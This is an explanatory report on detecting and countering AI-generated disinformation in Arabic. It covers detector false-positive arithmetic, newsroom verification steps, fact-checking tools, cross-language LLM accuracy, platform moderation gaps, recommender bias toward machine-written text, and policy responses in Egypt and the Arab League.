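Each AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says operators increasingly appear to combine models from several companies. In the African case, OpenAI found the operators trying to make videos with other firms' tools, but couldn't confirm which ones they eventually used. Someone who downloads an Arabic model such as Jais and runs it on their own computer may leave no record with any company.

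The reports also cover only the operations that a company looked for, found and chose to describe, in as much detail as it chose to give. An investigator who can't read Hausa will probably find fewer campaigns in Hausa. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* argues that AI companies should report threats as routinely as social media companies now do, so that researchers and journalists can follow how this activity changes. Regular reports that listed the language of every campaign would be especially useful for Arabic, because nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether Arabic campaigns are scarce or the companies haven't searched for them enough.

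Even when a campaign is known, it is hard to establish how many people it reached. Follower counts don't show how many people read the posts, and operators have good reason to exaggerate when they report to a superior or a client. OpenAI warns that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Stories that spread through private channels, such as family WhatsApp groups, are even harder to study because they leave few public traces.

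The detector studies and the campaigns in the table above mainly involve text, while many wartime fakes are images or video. An old photograph with a new caption can mislead people about a bombing without an accompanying article. If a person writes the caption and a model makes the picture, a text detector will correctly label the caption as human-written but miss the generated picture.

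## What newsrooms and platforms can do with this evidence

Newsrooms decide whether to publish or refute a story, and platforms decide whether to remove, label or promote a post. Tools that detect whether a person or a machine wrote a text are less helpful for these decisions than their benchmark scores suggest.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform runs a detector with 90% recall on 10,000 Arabic posts, 200 of them machine-written. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

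| | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Human-written posts flagged | 490 | 98 |
| All flagged posts | 670 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 65% |

At a 5% false positive rate, nearly three out of four flags are wrong because human posts are so much more common. The second column slightly overstates the detector's performance, because platforms usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, which also lowers recall. If recall fell to 60%, the detector would flag 120 machine posts and 98 human ones, and 55% of its flags would be right.

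These rates are optimistic for Arabic. The fourth-placed detector in the AraGenEval competition caught 85% of machine-written news articles but also wrongly flagged 32% of human-written ones. At those rates, about one in twenty of its flags would be right in this example. But if models wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 posts, two-thirds of the first detector's flags would be right, even at a 5% false positive rate.

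Even when a detector correctly flags a post as machine-written, the post may be true. Suppose that 50 of the 200 machine-written posts are fake, along with 300 of the human-written ones, and that the detector treats true and false posts alike. At the 5% rate, it flags 45 of the machine-written fakes and 15 of the human-written ones. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 60 fakes and 610 true posts, and leave 290 fakes online.

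Many of the honest machine-written texts may come from newsrooms. Journalists surveyed in May 2026 by BECID, a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, reported routinely using AI for tasks such as translation and language editing (*AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*). The survey didn't cover Arabic journalists, but a reporter in Amman has the same reasons to use a model to correct a draft.

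Light AI editing is enough to mislead detectors in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes a test with 400 human-written articles, which ten models polished at four settings. All the detectors attributed a significant number of articles to AI. The best commercial one, Originality.AI, was 92% accurate on ordinary articles, but it labelled about 88% of articles as AI-written after Mistral or Gemma 3 had slightly polished them. An editor who takes that label to mean a machine wrote the article will wrongly accuse the author, although the detector was arguably right that a model was involved.

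### Checking one suspicious article

In an invented example, a reader sends an Arabic newsroom a link to an article on an unfamiliar news site. The article, written in fluent Modern Standard Arabic, reports that contaminated water has killed four patients in the dialysis ward of a provincial hospital. It quotes an unnamed health official and shows ambulances outside a building at night.

A newsroom can start with the source, because that takes only a few minutes. It can check whether the web address imitates a known newspaper's, who registered it and when, and whether the reporter appears anywhere outside the site. An invented journalist is a strong warning sign, as the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" campaign showed, but an obscure site can still carry a true story.

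Next, the newsroom splits the claim into parts it can check separately: the hospital has a dialysis ward, four patients died, and the water caused their deaths. It searches for earlier fact-checks using several wordings, including dialect, since the rumour may have begun as a voice message. Then it calls the hospital, doctors and patients' families.

Officials may not answer newsrooms' questions. The Arab Fact-Checkers Network, part of the investigative group ARIJ, interviewed experts and journalists in ten Arab countries for *Studying information disorder in the Arab world*. Many said that official sources withhold information, which leaves room for rumours. A ministry's silence is therefore weak evidence for or against a claim, and people on the spot matter more. Kashif, a Palestinian fact-checking group, relies on such people in Gaza, according to DW Akademie's *AI in the Middle East*.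 A displaced team member there phones people he knows, journalists and medical staff. When posts claimed that pictures of dead children showed dolls, the team contacted the families for testimony or photographs.

The newsroom then checks the image. A reverse image search may turn up an older copy, and number plates, shop signs and ambulance markings may point to another country. If the picture turns out to show a fire abroad in 2019, the article has misused it, but its claim that four patients died may still be true.

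Authorship comes last because it doesn't show whether the story is true. The story is false if the hospital has no dialysis ward, and the basic story is true if the families confirm the deaths, whether a person or a model wrote it. A detector's score becomes useful once the newsroom knows that the story is false and wants to know who is behind it. A chatbot's reply left in the text, or the same story reworded on twenty related sites, may then be worth a second article.

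Not every newsroom can do all this. AFCN also surveyed 95 Arab media professionals in 2024 and found that many confused fact-checking before publication with proofreading or applying house policy. Media organisations said they lacked skilled fact-checkers, money and time.

### A verification tool with an Arabic menu

Some software follows nearly the same order. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Assistant, built by the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. It is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users.

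The user pastes in a web address, and the assistant extracts the text, images, videos and links. It then runs several checks:

- It compares the first 100 characters, and separately a longer part of the text, with claims that fact-checkers have already refuted.
- It looks up the site, or the individual account on a social network, in lists of unreliable sources and known fact-checkers.
- It searches for the images among known fakes and recommends tools for examining them, for instance to read their metadata or work out where somebody took them.
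- It rates the text for features such as subjectivity, persuasion techniques and machine authorship.

To judge authorship, the tool sorts sentences into four groups, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", and shows an overall percentage on a dial. The detectors come from Macko and colleagues (2023), who trained them on English, Spanish and Russian. Milner and colleagues cite that work's test results for six languages related to these, such as German and Ukrainian. Having menus in Arabic doesn't make the detector fit for Arabic text, but a journalist who sees the dial in Arabic could easily assume it does.

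Milner and colleagues also write that the detector focuses on machine text made for malicious purposes rather than for translation or grammar correction. That is hard to accept, because the wording of a sentence doesn't show why someone generated it.

Seventy-two people at an international fact-checking conference, including staff of Al Jazeera and AFP, rated their satisfaction with the assistant at an average of 3.56 out of 5. The survey did not measure how often it was right. The assistant's checks on sites and images are probably the most useful to an Arabic newsroom, since they depend least on the language of the article.

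### What Arabic fact-checkers use instead

The Arabic tools with the best-documented use help people find claims worth checking, but they don't detect machine writing. The British charity Full Fact adapted its software to Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects, and Arab fact-checkers reviewed the output. More than 25 members of the Arab network used it, according to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026).

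Fifteen of those organisations answered surveys before and after using the tools. Thirteen said that the tools significantly sped up their work. Twelve could now check speeches live, including seven that couldn't before. The number that could finish daily monitoring in under an hour rose from one to eight. These are users' own estimates, published by the charity that makes the tools and wants funding for them. But the need seems real, and it went unmet when Google cut its funding in 2025 and the Arab organisations lost access.

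Other fact-checking groups have built their own tools. DW Akademie reports that Fatabyyano, founded by the Jordanian Moath Althaher, was developing TrendCheck.AI, trained on ten years of the group's fact-checks. Kashif spent more than six months getting a chatbot to answer readers from its verified material, partly because few suppliers work in Arabic. Sawab, in Lebanon, began as a WhatsApp group, so its corrections could appear in the same app as many of the rumours. Its volunteers use a bot for research and editing, but still mostly write their instructions in English because the bot makes more mistakes in Arabic. The bot also has little information about Lebanese villages and confidently gives made-up answers.

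*AI generated challenges for fact checkers in the Arab world* reports that some Arab fact-checkers in the network's Facebook group doubted that detectors were reliable, while others wanted to combine them with manual checks. The evidence from Arabic news supports those doubts when a decision rests on a detector's score alone.

### Asking a chatbot whether a claim is true

Journalists and readers can also ask a chatbot whether a claim is true without working out who or what wrote it, but the answer may depend on the language they use. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on the same 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in each of eight languages. Each model had to answer with a single word, and the researchers measured how strongly it favoured "true" over "false". They report AUROC, which here means the chance that a model rates a random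 true claim above a random false one.

English averaged 0.870 and the other seven languages 0.823. Averaging the published scores for each language puts Arabic last, at 0.75. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | English | Arabic | Arabic after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.523 | 0.841 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.585 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.642 | 0.658 |
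| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.877 | 0.893 |

Three of the eight models account for most of the gap between Arabic and English. In the other five, Arabic trailed English by less than 0.04. Size helps but doesn't guarantee good results in Arabic, since DeepSeek 67B did badly and the much smaller Qwen 32B did well.

The smallest model's failure was not simply ignorance. Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside Llama 3B as it processed the Arabic claims, and this classifier scored 0.871. The model's internal state distinguished true claims from false ones, but its answers didn't. The correction in the last column moves the internal numbers for Arabic to where the model's final step expects them:

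*h*′ = (*h* − *μ*ₐᵣ) *R* + *μ*ₑₙ

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers for a claim, *μ*ₐᵣ and *μ*ₑₙ are the averages for Arabic and English claims, and *R* is a rotation.

A simplified version of the paper's example uses two numbers per claim. Suppose the model classifies claims as true or false using only the first number. In English, true claims sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, the same true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). Only the second number separates these, and the model doesn't use it. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), turns (4, 7) into (−1, 2). Rotating that by 90 degrees clockwise gives (2, 1), the position of the English version. The last step is to add the English average, which is (0, 0) here.

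A newsroom can't apply this correction to a commercial chatbot, because the correction requires access to the model's internal numbers. It can instead ask the chatbot the same question in Arabic and English and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Matching answers prove little, since the model may be wrong in both languages.

The experiment is a limited test of fact-checking. Ahmad and colleagues describe the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but they drew them from BMLAMA-53, a collection built to test models' general knowledge, and made the false ones by swapping in a wrong answer. A model that can name a country's capital may be unable to check a report of deaths in a provincial hospital last night. The experiment also left out the largest commercial chatbots, which can search the web.

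### Signals that only platforms have

A platform can see the article a newsroom sees, and also which accounts posted it, when, and alongside whom. If fifty accounts share the hospital story within ten minutes, each in slightly different words, a text detector that scores each short post separately may miss most of them, but the timing and the shared link are immediately noticeable.

| Signal | What a platform might notice | Main weakness |
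|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording typical of a model | Honest writers use models too |
| Account behaviour | A new account that posts every four minutes, day and night | Honest automated news feeds do the same |
| Coordination | Many accounts sharing one link within minutes | Activists and football fans also coordinate |
| Provenance | A signed record of how somebody made a picture | Most files have no such record |

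Platforms can measure behaviour and coordination without labelled text in the language, which is a large advantage for Arabic and smaller languages. These signals also work whether a person or a model wrote the posts, so a campaign can't avoid them by changing models or paying writers. But they don't show that a story is false, so somebody still has to check the claim in the right dialect.

Provenance records work better for pictures than for text. A standard called C2PA lets cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to a file, and the Verification Assistant's image tools include a check for it. Text loses such a record when someone copies and pastes it. WhatsApp also encrypts private messages, so the company can't routinely run a text detector on them.

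Knowing which network published a text can be more useful than analysing the text. Erdocia and Walsh report that fact-checkers found an Irish-language site belonging to Pravda, a pro-Russian network that copies its material into dozens of languages. They relied on informal contacts because nobody was systematically monitoring Irish-language content. A platform that already tracked the network could look for links to its sites in every language at once, without a detector for Irish.

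### Who moderates Arabic?

After software flags a suspicious post, a moderator has to understand it. Relative to the amount of content, platforms employ far fewer moderators for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese than for English. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies, including Meta, TikTok and YouTube, using staff numbers they must publish under European law. These European figures are only indirect evidence about moderation in countries such as Egypt and Morocco.

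An Arabic-language moderator may not understand the dialect of a particular post. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation in Washington, studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of North Africa. It reports that automated systems often perform poorly in languages of the Global South because they are trained on inadequate data and miss cultural meanings. The Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), which summarises the research, adds that users in the region increasingly distrust social media companies, especially American ones. People who distrust a platform may well ignore its warning labels.

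The shortage can be worse in other languages. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, describes a TikTok moderator, Bereket Tsegay, who spent his days watching videos he didn't understand. Erdocia and Walsh cite reports that one large video platform had more than 15,000 moderators for English and none for Irish. According to leaked documents they also cite, another platform spent 87% of its misinformation classification budget on English. Those documents are several years old, so spending may have changed.

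When moderation is weak, platforms leave harmful posts up because nobody recognises them and delete harmless ones because software misreads them. New rules won't fix either problem. CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist* summarises Mahmoud Elmasry's argument that the major platforms already prohibit harassment and manipulated content but often fail to detect or remove them in Arabic. A platform might therefore do more good by hiring people who understand Moroccan or Sudanese Arabic before it buys a machine-text detector. Erdocia and Walsh recommend that companies publish moderation figures for each language and that regulators push companies to allocate staff by risk instead of market size.

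### How recommenders rank machine-written fakes

Platforms also decide which posts people see first. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) simulated how adding machine-written news affects this ranking. They used only English celebrity news, so the study provides no direct evidence on Arabic.

Hu and colleagues trained two news recommenders on the Twitter activity of 5,000 users. Each recommender turns every article into a list of numbers, combines the articles a user has read or shared into a profile, and ranks new articles by how well they match that profile. The recommenders first ranked only human-written articles, half of them real and half fake. The researchers then added a machine version of every article, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini to paraphrase the real news and to produce the fakes in three ways. The table shows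 how one recommender, LSTUR, filled the top five places when Llama wrote the machine versions.

| Candidates | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written articles only | 56.6% | 43.4% |
| With paraphrased fakes | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| With fakes rewritten to be more convincing | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| With fakes written from a title and main content | 53.2% | 46.8% |

Real news lost its entire lead in one case and part of it in the others. GPT-4o mini had a weaker effect. Real news kept nearly 53% of the top places when the model wrote "more convincing" fakes.

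The recommender seems to have favoured machine-written news, whether real or fake. In that GPT-4o mini test, machine-written real news took 29.5% of the top places and machine fakes 25.8%, ahead of human-written real news (23.1%) and human fakes (21.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the language model inside the recommender favours text it can easily predict. This doesn't fully explain the rankings, because the fakes written from a title were the most predictable of all but ranked below human fakes at this stage. They overtook real news only later, in simulations where much of the recommender's training data was machine-written.

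The simulation left out moderation and used older recommenders that rely mainly on an article's text. Commercial feeds also weigh signals such as popularity and friendships, so the effect could be smaller there. An Arabic recommender built on a different language model might show a different preference. A platform could run a small test by having a language model paraphrase a few thousand true Arabic articles and checking whether its recommender ranks the paraphrases above the originals.

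If recommenders favour machine-written text, ranking all such text lower would be a poor remedy, because it would also demote agency reports that a newspaper has translated with a model. Hu and colleagues suggest reducing the recommender's bias towards machine text and taking credibility into account in the ranking, which would target the problem better.

### Labels and laws

The best argument for platforms labeling machine-written text is honesty, since readers may reasonably want to know that no reporter witnessed the events described. *AI generated challenges for fact checkers in the Arab world* notes that some media outlets in the region pass on AI-generated content without properly disclosing its source. Labels would also give researchers better data on how much machine-written text circulates.

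But readers can easily mistake a label about who wrote a story for a judgment about whether it is true. Fake-news detectors learned to treat machine writing as false, and readers could do the same. They might distrust a true hospital story because it is labelled "AI-generated", and a lie written by a person might gain their trust because it has no label. In the experiment with American policy messages, labelling a message as AI-generated also didn't stop it from persuading people.

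An AI label is usually accurate when the publisher declares that it used a model, but people who want to deceive won't declare it. A label based on a detector is a guess. At a 5% false positive rate, the platform in the first example would publicly mislabel 490 human-written posts to catch 180 machine-written ones. For Arabic text, it seems wiser to use detector scores only to decide which posts moderators check first, and to let authors appeal against any public label. Labels should also distinguish "written by AI" from "edited with AI", since a reporter who used a model to fix the grammar still did the reporting.

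Wrongful flags are more dangerous where publishing false news is a crime. In December 2025, Egypt's government announced an AI platform to identify what officials call false or misleading reports about the state, society and the economy. Tabikha (2025), in *Egypt to use AI to tackle false news with harsher penalties considered*, reports that a cabinet office developed the platform and was testing it as a support tool that analyses published news and images for review. The government was also considering tougher penalties. A journalist who reports hospital deaths that a ministry denies could then be accused of false news by the government responsible for those hospitals. The announcement does not specifically concern machine authorship, but a detector's wrong verdict could make such an accusation look more scientific than it is.

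The Arab experts who contributed to AFCN's study, 124 in all, disagreed about criminal penalties for disinformation. Some saw the lack of penalties as a problem, while others said that such laws often harm press freedom. AFCN recommends balanced laws that don't restrict the media, and clearer, more accurate official information. Better official information would help fact-checkers directly, because a prompt, documented answer from the health ministry can settle the hospital story, which no text detector can do.

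### The Arab League's call

At a seminar held with Cairo University's Faculty of Mass Communication in early November 2026, the Arab League called on its member states to develop joint mechanisms for verifying information and countering disinformation, including false content made by AI, according to Arab News' *Arab League urges joint action against disinformation, AI-generated false content* (2026). Ahmed Rashid Khattabi, the league's assistant secretary-general for media, also urged Arab countries to teach media literacy throughout their school curricula, according to رمزى (2026), in *الجامعة العربية تتجه لإدخال التربية الإعلامية بالمناهج الدراسية لمواجهة التضليل*.

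A call at a seminar doesn't commit any member state to act. Governments would still have to agree on what a joint mechanism does, who pays for it and who decides whether a report is false. If ministries decide, the mechanism could spread the risks of national false-news laws across borders. A shared, independently run Arabic database of checked claims would be safer and more useful. A quick way to start would be to restore Arab fact-checkers' access to the claim-finding tools they lost in 2025.
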